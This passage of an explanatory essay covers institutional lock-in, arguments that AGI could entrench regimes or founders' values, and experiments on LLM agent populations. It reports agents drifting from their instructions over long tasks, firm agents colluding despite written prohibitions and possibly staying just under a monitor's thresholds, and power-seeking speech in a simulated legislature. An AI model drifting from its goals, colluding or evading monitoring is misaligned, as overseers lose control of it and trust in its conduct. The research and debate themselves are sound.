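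On this definition, a juncture can be critical without producing change. If a government nearly falls and reformers nearly win, but the old order recovers, the period was still critical because a different choice could have mattered. A researcher who looks only at dramatic reforms will miss such cases and overestimate how often critical junctures produce change. The definition also requires naming the institution, because a crisis may leave a country's party system open to change while barely affecting its courts.

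Showing that a particular period was critical is hard because it requires evidence about what might have happened otherwise. David sets two tests for path dependence at such a branch point. First, several paths must have been feasible, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon have drifted back to a common one. Second, the selection must have been either an unintended result of many people's actions or the work of a dominant actor who gave little weight to the consequences that later observers care about. Deliberate design can pass the second test, for example if a minister carefully chooses a voting system to win the next election but hardly considers its effects over the next century.

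David also warns that a single founding moment followed by permanent lock-in is an idealisation, useful for explaining how history can matter. Real cases usually involve a succession of junctures, and disturbances from politics, culture or the physical environment can push a system off a path that had seemed settled. A group that misses the founding may therefore get another chance, though it can't know when, and by then others may have organised to defend the existing rules.

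### Measuring effects over centuries

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson compared 64 former colonies in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001) to measure the lasting effects of early institutions. They argued that Europeans settled in large numbers where few of them died of disease, and built institutions there that protected property. Where settlers died quickly, the colonisers set up institutions for extracting wealth, which lasted after independence. The economists used the death rates of early settlers to isolate the part of modern property protection that stems from colonial history, assuming that those rates affect present incomes only through institutions. They estimated that raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could in the long run increase Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold.

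David Albouy (2012) re-examined the mortality data in a comment in the same journal and found that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned rates from other countries, often on weak or conflicting evidence. The data also combined death rates for soldiers on campaign, labourers and bishops, who faced quite different risks. After he adjusted for these problems, the link between mortality and property protection was no longer robust, and many of the estimates of institutions' effect on income became too imprecise to use. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that their result holds once they limit the influence of extreme mortality figures. The dispute is still open, so the sevenfold estimate is best treated as one side's figure.

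In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Melissa Dell (2010) studied a forced labour system called the mita. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities made communities inside a fixed boundary send a seventh of their adult men to the mines at Potosí and Huancavelica. Dell compared places just inside the boundary with similar places just outside. She estimated that the mita lowers household consumption today by about 25 per cent and raises the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points. Her explanation is that large estates were rarer inside the boundary, while estate owners outside it had the influence to obtain roads and other public goods.

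Dell compares neighbouring places, which share soils, markets and much else, so her study rules out many rival explanations that a comparison of Nigeria with Chile cannot. The mita ended two centuries ago, but the pattern of property and public works that had formed around it lasted.

The same likeness between neighbours causes a statistical problem for this field. Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, points out that nearby places tend to be alike in almost everything measured, so a hundred neighbouring districts provide much less independent information than a hundred unrelated ones. Kelly took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable with artificial noise that was similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, the noise commonly explained modern outcomes better than the real historical variable did. A very small reported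 margin of error in such a study therefore deserves little trust until its author has run a test of this kind, though Kelly's results do not show that early institutions left no trace.

### Change behind an unchanged text

All these accounts explain why institutions or their effects persist. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) that institutions also change a great deal between crises, often while the formal rules stay in place. They describe layering, drift and conversion, as well as the open replacement of old rules by new ones.

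In layering, reformers add new rules beside the old ones. A government that cannot abolish a public pension might introduce subsidised private accounts. If richer workers come to rely on those accounts, the public pension may lose its most influential supporters, even though all its rules remain in place.

Drift happens when circumstances change and people leave the rule alone. The American federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour for more than fifteen years after 2009. As prices rose, that wage bought less and less, and opponents of a higher minimum only had to prevent a vote.

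In conversion, people turn an existing rule to a new purpose. Thelen's example, from her book *How Institutions Evolve* (2004), is a German law of 1897 that gave associations of artisans authority over apprenticeships. The government wanted the law to strengthen artisans, a conservative class, against the labour movement. Over the following century, industrial firms and then trade unions gained a place in the training system, and the system became one of the supports of organised labour.

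In Mahoney and Thelen's account, which of these happens depends on whether defenders of the old rule can block its repeal and on how much discretion people have in applying it. If defenders can't block repeal, reformers can replace the rule openly when discretion is small, and tend to convert it when discretion is wide. If defenders can block repeal, reformers tend towards layering when discretion is small, and drift is likely when discretion is wide. A founder who makes a rule almost impossible to repeal may therefore preserve its wording but still lose control of its effects to people who interpret it or who can block updates to it.

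## What changes when members can be copied and designed

Founders of human institutions usually lose control of them because they must rely on officials who die, retire and have aims of their own. The German apprenticeship law of 1897, for example, came to help organised labour because, over a century, people with new aims took over applying it. But the owner of an AI system can copy it exactly, keep the copy for as long as the storage lasts, and train it towards particular goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this could let an institution pursue its founders' goals for millions of years. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

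### What has unsettled human institutions

When a ruler dies, the successor may want something different. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg, who calculated that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, since most dictators may fall for other reasons, but a regime that survives those still has to replace its leader eventually. An AGI would not age, and an accident or an assassin could not destroy it if copies existed elsewhere.

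Founders also fail to pass on their values intact. Children disagree with their parents, and new generations of voters hold different opinions from the old. Designers of AI systems could choose what their successors prefer, and MacAskill thinks people will probably be able to do the same with their biological children, given good enough technology. Such control could remove a source of improvement as well as a source of instability. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress happens the same way, it might stop in a society that designs each generation to agree with the last.

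Rulers need soldiers, police and administrators, any of whom may refuse an order. Coups often succeed because the army leads them or stands aside. If loyal AGI systems filled all those posts, the regime would not face the danger of such a coup, and its subjects would lose the protection that disobedient officials sometimes give them. A registry's staff provide the same kind of check on a small scale. For example, a moderator who thinks a ban is unjust can object or resign.

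Rivals have ended many regimes that were stable at home. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Rivals can also unsettle a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. AI would remove rivals only if it led to a world government, a single dominant power, or weapons and defences that made conquest hopeless.

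New technology can change which values spread. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism. AGI would probably speed up invention at first, so technology's effect on values might grow before it shrank. The effect would disappear only at technological maturity, when all major technologies exist. Finnveden and his co-authors think it might stop mattering sooner if one coalition were so dominant that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it.

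### The argument of "AGI and Lock-in"

Suppose the founders of a state want to preserve its constitution indefinitely. They first have to store what they mean by it, which a written text does only in part. With AGI, they could spend years discussing hard cases with an AI system until it understood their intentions, and then save the whole system.

Digital storage makes small errors easy to correct. If a fault changes one of several copies of a file, a computer can compare the copies and restore the version that most of them share. As long as faults occur independently, the chance that most copies suffer the same fault falls exponentially with the number of copies. The same method protects calculations with little extra computation. Protecting a calculation of *w* steps raises the number of steps to something proportional to *w* log *w*, so the overhead per step grows slowly even for enormous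 calculations. Earthquakes and fires can damage many copies at once, but copies on other continents would survive. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid.

Someone must then carry out the stored intentions. This step assumes a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. The three writers say nobody has solved it, but they give three reasons for thinking an institution would need to solve only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. The systems' values would only have to be close to the founders'. And the institution could use slow, expensive methods to check its systems, because it could stop anyone else from running faster, unchecked systems.

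The last reason applies only if the institution is dominant. A state with strong competitors could not ban their systems, and would have to make its own systems both loyal and competitive, which may be much harder. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than ordinary human politics is to continue.

Even a loyal AGI has to keep learning, which might change what it wants. People seem to store their values in tangled habits and intuitions, and if AGI systems do too, new experience could shift their values. The proposed remedy is to restart original copies of the AGI. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

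An institution could check an AGI judge that has ruled on contracts for fifty years by starting several copies of the judge as it was on its first day. It would tell each copy about a current case, presenting the evidence and arguments in a different order each time, and let the copies compare their conclusions. If they agreed that the experienced judge had broken a rule they never wanted broken, the institution would reset the judge to an earlier state. Systems that have learned little can also supervise those that have learned a lot. Tools for reading a system's internal computations might reveal a change of goals before it affected any ruling.

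A vote among copies works well against random errors. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000. But copies of one system are likely to make the same mistakes, so an argument that misleads one copy can mislead all eleven and produce a unanimous wrong vote.

The fresh copies also know nothing about the past fifty years. They have to learn enough to understand the case, and this could cause the drift they are meant to detect. Experiments with present-day agents suggest the worry is reasonable. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it evaluated strayed further from their instructions over long tasks that required adaptation and put them under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent agents had to maximise profits for a hedge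 fund in a simulated stock market. They were good at keeping to this goal under pressure, but when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift and did not correct it.

A fresh judge reading a drifted judge's files would be in a similar position. These experiments tested language models following instructions, so they are weak evidence about goals trained into an AGI. But they do suggest that an institution should not let a system under suspicion write the briefing for the copies that will judge it.

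If the fresh copies kept disagreeing, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a cautious enough institution could choose a safe, second-best option and keep its systems away from the troublesome argument. It could even halt philosophy or all technological progress. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, though they admit they cannot identify and exclude every source of it. They are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could survive that long in complete stagnation. Such an institution would be stable partly because it avoided finding out whether its founders had been wrong. They also acknowledge that constantly resetting minds could be a moral catastrophe if those minds have interests.

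The last step in the argument is protection from disruption, which explicitly assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Copies in many places would survive local disasters, and a civilisation that ran on nuclear power or stored energy could outlast the years of darkness after an asteroid strike. Loyal AGI systems could do all the essential work and watch everyone who might rebel.

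Watching everyone would once have been far too expensive. The writers estimate that in 2022, it cost $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year, to rent about as much computing power as a human brain uses. Giving each of eight billion people a watcher with that much computing power would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the cost below $900 a person a year. The writers think much less surveillance would probably be enough if it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are less sure about cyberattacks, which might be more damaging in a world that had centralised its power, and they make an exception for alien civilisations.

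All of this is about what would be feasible if powerful people wanted it and paid for it. Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely that is, and they accept that almost nobody might choose to build an institution they could not later change. They also think values could become stable without much deliberate effort, for example if people stopped ageing and technology stopped advancing. A stable institution would not have to be bad, since it could protect basic rights while leaving everything else open to votes and moral reflection.

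A registry could use some of the same methods without dominating anyone. OpenClaw's foundation might train a model on ClawHub's policy, let it review every new skill, and restart the original model each month to check whether the reviewer's rulings had shifted. If this worked, the foundation's reading of its policy could stay fixed through many changes of staff. This could easily preserve the policy for ten years, though not lock it in for millions, because publishers could still leave and the foundation could still change its mind.

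### MacAskill's further mechanisms

MacAskill accepts this account of AGI-based institutions and adds that they would not require a single world power. Two countries could agree that all their military and police AI systems would enforce a treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify this. Either country might want such a treaty to avoid war, even if it did not want to control the distant future.

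He also describes ways individuals could hold on to power or keep their values fixed. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained a close imitation of it, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that copies of a selfish person might fight one another, each pursuing its own happiness. Newly designed AI systems that all cared about the same outcome would be safer for a dictator than copies of himself.

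A ruler who can design the population may not need many police. MacAskill expects the subjects of such a dictatorship to support it sincerely, because they would have been designed to. Even without a dictator, if parents and companies all create beings who share the moral views of the day, those views could last even though nobody planned it.

People might also change themselves. A religious zealot who could edit their own beliefs might choose to become incapable of doubt. A milder change could have the same result if the person also chose to want to keep it, for example by wanting to obey a certain teacher and never wanting to lose that desire. MacAskill worries that social pressure could make such changes common, for instance as proof of loyalty to a group. They matter most for the long term if the people who make them will hold power for a very long time.

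MacAskill's remaining mechanisms reduce disruption from outside. Advanced technology would help leaders forecast trouble and avoid mistakes. If power became concentrated worldwide, competition between countries and ideologies would weaken, and a dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument. He also thinks the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

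Even without a single ruler, borders could become permanent if holding territory became much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but star systems might always be easy to defend. Whoever received them first, through a race or an auction, might then keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that launching small spacecraft at close to the speed of light towards every star system in the Milky Way, and towards the galaxies beyond, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Star systems could therefore be allocated soon after the technology arrives. This argument depends on guesses about warfare between stars, which nobody can test.

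All these mechanisms leave open what a copy is entitled to. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) use a small simulation to show how much that depends on the rules. Sixteen AI providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning skills carried out 64 route-planning tasks for eight customers. Under one set of rules, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and kept its pay. Under another, the original provider licensed the skill to temporary workers and collected the pay, while the workers had no accounts and existed for only one task. Under a third, each copy was a successor that inherited its source's commitments but not its bank balance, and shared its duties with the rest of its lineage.

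The work was identical in all three cases, including the routes and completion times, but the first and third sets of rules produced 40 economic participants and the second produced 24. The simulation shows that the technology of copying does not determine who owns a copy or who gets paid for its work. It does not show which arrangement works best. Whichever rule a society adopts first will create owners with a reason to defend it, and under the licensing rule the copies would have no accounts of their own to use in opposing those owners.

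### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime does not need all this technology at the start. Rulers who can turn ten secure years into twenty, and then into forty, have reached what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He adapts the term from the study of ageing, where people would reach escape velocity if medicine added more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. MacAskill does not estimate how likely a regime is to achieve this.

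Suppose that a regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period. Its chance of surviving ten periods is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and over enough periods it is almost certain to fall. Now suppose that the rulers use each period to halve the risk in the next, so that it falls from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The chance of lasting forever is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

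Both regimes have a 10 per cent chance of falling in the first period, but one will eventually fall and the other probably never will. The regime that will probably survive has a 19 per cent chance of ever falling, with 10 percentage points of that in the first period and another 4.5 in the second, so opponents who wait a few periods will have missed most of their opportunity.

The result depends on the risk shrinking towards zero. If the rulers can never reduce it below 0.1 per cent a period, perhaps because some cyberattacks will always get through, the chance of surviving a thousand periods is about 30 per cent and keeps falling. Whether permanent lock-in is possible therefore depends less on how secure a regime is today than on whether some small risk will always remain. For anyone living under it, a regime that lasts a thousand periods may be just as bad as a permanent one.

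MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come before anyone has the means to control the distant future. A government might only need to stay in power until AGI arrives and then use AGI to stay longer. He suggests this could happen even with values he likes. The American founders put liberal ideas into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries, and if the United States led the development of superintelligence, AGI-based institutions might preserve those ideas for much longer.

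He also expects rulers to try to stay in power, because rapid change would frighten them, longer lives would let them enjoy power for longer, and measures against terrorism, such as surveillance, would also help protect their position. But many rulers in history have wanted to stay in power and failed. The calculation above assumes that each period of security reduces the risk in the next, but rulers often use their time badly, and repression can make new enemies.

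### Why an AI society might be easier to reform

The properties that help a ruler to preserve an institution could also help a reformer to change it. Mullainathan (2019) argues in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* that software is much easier to change than human brains. He compares racial discrimination by employers with racial bias that he and his colleagues found in an algorithm used in American health care. Training people to overcome unconscious bias has modest effects at best, but his team and the algorithm's manufacturer had each already built a prototype that would fix the algorithm.

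Software can also be easier to examine than people. In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue that algorithms force people to specify far more than a human decision-maker usually does, which gives investigators more ways to probe decisions. An employer may not know why she rejected an applicant, but an investigator can give an AI agent the same application a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, and see what alters its decision. Kleinberg and his colleagues say that gaining this advantage would require changes to the law.

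Copying would also weaken one cause of lock-in in human institutions, the time needed to retrain everyone. The typists in Earle Strong's test each needed more than 100 hours to regain their old speed on a new keyboard. At that rate, a million human typists would need more than 100 million hours. If the typists were copies of one AI system, its developer could retrain a single copy and replace the rest with copies of it. They could all switch on the same night, so none would have to go first.

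A bad norm might disappear in the same way. Suppose the agents in a market have learned to refuse business from newcomers. Among people, such a habit could last for generations, and anyone who broke it might lose customers. A developer who supplied all the agents could retrain them together, so none would have to risk breaking the norm alone.

This works best when one developer supplies the whole population. No single update would reach all the agents on OpenClaw, because they have different models and owners. Some arrangements also lie outside the agents, so retraining every member of a market would not redistribute its property, cancel its contracts or rewrite the other software that depends on it.

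An AI society may be easy to reform for whoever controls the training, but harder to reform than a human society for everyone else in it. A reader commenting on one of Robin Hanson's essays, discussed below, observed that a landlord treats a reliable tenant well partly because another would be hard to find, and that this reason disappears if someone can copy the most productive and least demanding worker at will. Human workers have often won reforms by threatening to stop work, but agents that their owner could replace in a minute could not make that threat.

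If agents interact a hundred times as fast as people, they can accumulate ten years of experience with a rule in about five weeks. They could try several versions of the rule and discard the bad ones before a human legislature finished its first hearing. But they could also settle into a bad practice within those five weeks, before any person noticed.

Speed helps agents learn only when the evidence also arrives quickly. Agents could soon discover that an auction rule invites cheating, because cheats would exploit it within hours, but they would still have to wait twenty years to see how a lending rule affects human borrowers over that period. A fast society might therefore become good at correcting mistakes that harm its members, while mistakes that harm outsiders persist.

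### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021) that rigid regimes would be too expensive to survive competition. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that a government of digital people could program their virtual environment to reset whenever power was about to change hands. Hanson replies that in a competitive economy of brain emulations, the emulations would do nearly all the work, including building and powering the computers they run on. If a government replaced them with copies from generations ago, those copies would know how to work only in a world that no longer existed. Spying on workers and restricting what they can read would also slow them down, so societies without these controls would overtake the regime.

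Even slightly slower growth is enough to make this a serious objection. If one institution grows by 8 per cent a year because it checks its systems thoroughly, and a less careful rival that starts at the same size grows by 10 per cent, the careful one will be only two-fifths of its rival's size after fifty years. The repeated tests and layers of supervisors that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose to guard against drift would slow an institution's growth in this way.

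In a comment under the essay, Karnofsky replied that the full reset was an extreme case. A government could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research, which would make the policy less of a competitive disadvantage. Preserving many of the other things a regime might care about would do little to weaken its ability to compete. Countries with very different religions, rulers and laws have long competed on roughly equal terms, and keeping the same family on the throne need not make a state less productive.

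Finnveden and his co-authors give another reason to doubt that competition would select for particular values. An AGI devoted to a dead founder and an AGI devoted to making money would both benefit from efficient factories and strong defences. If each is equally good at building them, competition will eliminate wasteful practices without favouring either goal. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against regimes that need a lot of resources for control than against stable values held by willing members. It is unknown how many resources it will take to keep AI systems' values stable, and this could decide which kind of regime is more relevant.

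Hanson separately objects to the idea that AI would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely and still change their values a great deal. Software can also last forever, yet it changes and decays. He is right that immortality alone does not guarantee stability. But firms and nations have had to employ people, and none has been able to restart its founders to check on their successors. His examples therefore leave open whether long life combined with those checks would be enough.

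Immortality doesn't help anyone take over the world either, since many immortal beings could go on competing. Hanson thinks that MacAskill's book relies on a scenario known as "foom", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it overpowers everyone else, and he considers this unlikely. MacAskill's later essay describes a less extreme route: if each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a country or alliance with a small lead could soon be far ahead of the others. This route still requires growth to accelerate sharply, so anyone who expects gradual progress shared among many countries has good reason to think a single dominant power less likely.

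Hanson says he does worry about a world government with no outside competitors, and about places where defence is so easy that competitors hardly matter. Finnveden, Riedel, Shulman and MacAskill expect lock-in under similar conditions. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely those conditions are.

They also disagree about what to do. MacAskill's book favours a long period of reflection before humanity commits itself to anything permanent, with limits on how far any one country or ideology can dominate in the meantime. He recognises the paradox that some institutions would have to be locked in to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to restrain competition between nations could itself become the dominant power that people fear. A registry faces a smaller version of this problem if it gives one body the power to retrain every agent. That body could correct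 a harmful norm within days, but if it made a mistake, there might be no differently trained agents left whose better results would reveal it.

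## What has been observed in populations of AI agents

Researchers can start many identical populations of AI agents, give them different rules and compare the results. This comes close to rerunning the founding of a state to see whether a different constitution would have lasted, which nobody can do. The experiments show that agents can form shared habits quickly and that rules can change agents' behaviour a great deal. Researchers need a stricter test to find out whether an early rule persists after the reason for it has gone.

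### A test for lock-in

A hypothetical experiment starts with eighty identical markets, each with the same agents and one persistent cheat. In forty, the founders rule that a newcomer may trade only if an existing member vouches for it, while in the other forty anyone may trade. After a thousand trades, researchers remove the cheats, tell all the agents that they may keep, drop or adopt the vouching rule, and observe what they do.

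Let *a* be the share of markets still following the rule among those that started with it, and *b* the share following it at the same time among those that didn't. The gap *a* − *b* measures how much the founders' choice still matters. If both shares reach 20 per cent, the gap is zero and the choice no longer has an effect. If *a* is 80 per cent and *b* is 10 per cent after ten thousand more trades, the choice still makes a difference of 70 percentage points, long after the rule stopped being useful.

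Without the forty open markets, a researcher who saw vouching survive could not tell whether the early rule caused it or the agents would have taken up vouching anyway. If the cheats stayed, the rule might last simply because it worked. A researcher who stopped watching after fifty trades could mistake a slow change for no change.

How long a rule must last to count as locked in depends on how quickly the rest of the population changes. Suppose agents adopt a rule after one of them cheats, and each remembers only its last five trades. If the rule lasts another five hundred trades, it has far outlasted any agent's memory of the cheating. That result would still apply only to that population over that period. A long-run forecast would also have to account for new members, better models and owners who change their minds.

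Törnberg proposes comparing matched populations under different rules, which would provide the first part of this test. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* adds that researchers should vary how a society repairs a breakdown in cooperation, but it is a proposal without results.

### How quickly conventions form and how easily they fall

A naming experiment comes close to this test in some respects. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language-model agents play a game in which their only aim is to match their partner's choice. A program draws two agents at random from a population of 24, and each picks a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent can see a record of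 its last five games. Its instructions don't mention a wider population, and nothing rewards it for agreeing with everybody.

With each of four models, the population nevertheless settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds of play across the population with Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer with the older Llama-2. Populations of 200 agents converged at a similar speed, and agents with 26 letters to choose from also settled on one.

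Which letter won depended partly on chance and partly on the model. In a version with two letters, Q and M, Llama-3.1 agents with no record of past games chose each about half the time. By their third game, 56 per cent chose M. This preference came from how agents reacted to failure. Agents that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45 per cent. As agents met others with longer histories, such asymmetries added up, and a population whose members each looked neutral at first could strongly favour one convention.

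This lean makes the outcome less path-dependent. If one letter wins in nearly every run, the order of the early games hardly matters, and someone who knows the model can forecast the winner. An AI society's default arrangement may therefore depend more on the developer of its model than on its founders. The developer might not notice the lean, since testing one agent at a time would not reveal it.

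Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions that had already settled. They filled every agent's memory with successful games on one letter, added committed agents that always played the other, and repeated the test with the letters swapped. In populations of 48 Llama-3 agents, a single committed agent (2 per cent) was enough to overturn the convention on the weaker letter. In one case with Llama-2, the committed group had to be 67 per cent of the population. Experiments with human players had put the threshold at about 25 per cent.

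Unchallenged conventions generally stayed in place, except in Llama-3.1 populations, which abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The starting convention made little difference to where those populations ended up, so the gap in the test above would have closed. A small group of dissenters would have achieved nothing in the Llama-2 case.

The experiment does not test what happens when the reason for a convention disappears. The only reason to play Q was that others played it, and they kept doing so until the committed agents arrived. The agents also had nothing to hold them to the old letter except a record of five games, or three for Llama-3. In a real market, contracts and other people's software might refer to the old convention, making it harder to replace. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the thresholds are a poor guide to current agents. The wide range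 between models is more informative, because it suggests that how quickly a convention forms does not indicate how firmly it holds.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg doubted that the conventions had emerged from interaction. Flint Ashery and his co-authors describe and answer their two objections in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The first is that agreement is trivial if agents keep using whichever letter last succeeded. The second is that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. When Barrie and Törnberg showed a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid convergence.

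The reply points out that the model was describing a game between two players. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they faced one opponent or a whole population, they always answered one opponent. If agents had strictly followed the advice for two players, each pair would have kept playing whichever of Q or M it first agreed on, and the population would never have settled on one of them. Memorisation also doesn't explain why a committed minority can overturn a convention, since the textbook strategy is to stay with the convention that has won.

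This is a good answer to the claim that the models were reproducing an outcome they already knew, but it doesn't explain where their habits in each game came from. Llama-3.1 agents kept a letter after a success 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 per cent of the time. Those two habits are the main reason the agents reach agreement, and the models may well have learned them from texts about such games. If so, a model with different training might form conventions much more slowly or keep them much longer.

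### Written prohibitions and enforced rules

Agents lose nothing by giving up a letter of the alphabet once others have done so, but the agents in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had a reason to break the rule being studied. In that study, two agents run competing firms that can each produce the same two goods. In every round, each firm decides how much of each good to make, and the price of a good falls as its total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms can collude without communicating if each concentrates on one good and leaves the other to its rival.

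With the values used in an earlier experiment, which this one was designed to replicate, collusion is worth about 356 a round to each firm. The price of each good is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total amount produced. One firm can make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and its rival's costs are the reverse. If both firms compete in both goods, each earns about 1,444 a round and the goods sell for about 63. If each makes only its cheaper good and acts as a monopolist, each earns 1,800 and the price rises to 70.

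Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterring it:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the gain from collusion, *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, and *S* is the expected loss if it does. Treating each round separately, with a gain of 356 and a 50% chance of a penalty, *S* would have to be at least 711 to deter collusion. A prohibition with no penalty has an *S* of zero, so on this account it should not deter a firm that cares only about profit.

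The study compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, each firm's instructions prohibited it. In the third, one program monitored public market data for signs of collusion, and another issued warnings, fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit and, as a last resort, temporary suspensions from the market. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced their penalties. Each regime had 90 runs, spread over three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

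On a scale from 0 to 4, collusion averaged 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the written prohibition and 1.82 with enforcement. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent with the prohibition and 5.6 per cent with enforcement. Enforcement reduced average collusion in all six pairings. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the prohibition than without it.

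The measured fall in collusion under enforcement may overstate the real one. The monitoring program looked for concentrated markets and specialised firms, and the researchers scored collusion with closely related measures. A firm could therefore have learned to stay just below the program's thresholds, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and his colleagues acknowledge. The programs also had to intervene often, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and taking action in 81 of the 90 runs, so most firms did not simply read the rules and comply.

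Every run kept the same regime throughout, so the experiment shows only that enforcement works while it is in place. A researcher could test whether the effect lasts by stopping the fines halfway through a run and comparing those firms with firms that had never faced fines. The theory behind the experiment suggests that the firms would return to colluding once the fines stopped, because it explains compliance as a response to penalties. But the agents also write plans and lessons for themselves and reread them before each decision. A firm that had written itself a plan to compete in both goods might keep doing so without the fines.

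A different test would be to remove the reason for the rule. If costs changed so much that each firm could make only one good cheaply, specialisation would be efficient and buyers might gain from it. But the monitoring program has fixed thresholds, so it would keep fining firms for specialising, whatever they had learned, until someone edited the file that contains the rule. To find out whether such a rule is locked in, one would have to study the people who can edit that file.

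### Charters, elections and power

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated politics among 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister and a mediator. DeepSeek-R1 played the politicians and citizens, and GPT-4o played the mediator. Each character had a detailed biography, with fears and a hidden agenda. The simulation ran for ten legislative sessions, with a 40 per cent budget shortfall in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth.

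Srinivasan and Patapati measured power-seeking with an index. A program searched speeches, bills and media reports for language such as a proposal to ban the minority party from a debate, and weighted each example by severity. The index averaged 1.85 with weak rules and unmoderated debate, 0.92 when the legislators' and prime minister's instructions included a charter of principles, and 0.45 when a mediator also guided the debate. The number of policies enacted rose from two to nine.

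Different measures may explain much of the contrast between these results and the market experiment, where a written prohibition did almost nothing. The charter told politicians to include minorities and put public welfare first, and the index counted statements hostile to those aims, so an agent could lower its score by choosing its words better. The market experiment counted only changes in production, and complying meant giving up profit. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that their index is a rough proxy and that they ran each arrangement only a few times.

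They also report that policies became more stable, with their stability score rising from 0.40 to 0.88. But citizens' welfare rose too, so the legislators had little reason to reverse what they had passed, and the added stability is not a sign of lock-in. To test for lock-in, someone would have to withdraw the charter after a few sessions, or make one of the policies harmful, and then see whether the legislators kept to it.

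In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave elections material consequences. They ran 24 worlds of six agents for up to 25 days, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay in the world. The agents could gain more energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three puzzles were available each day. In six worlds, an elected agent decided who got the puzzles. In another six, the agents held the same elections, but the winner was a figurehead and the system gave out the puzzles at random.

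Giving the winner real power made the agents more unequal. Zhang and Shang averaged the Gini coefficients for puzzle assignments and energy, which run from 0 for perfect equality towards 1. The average was 0.085 higher where the winner had real power, and nearly all of the difference came from energy. Elected allocators gave themselves more work, but they also left fewer days without any assignments, and the longest time an agent went without a puzzle was shorter on average. The statistical evidence only just met the standard Zhang and Shang had set in advance, which is unsurprising with twelve worlds.

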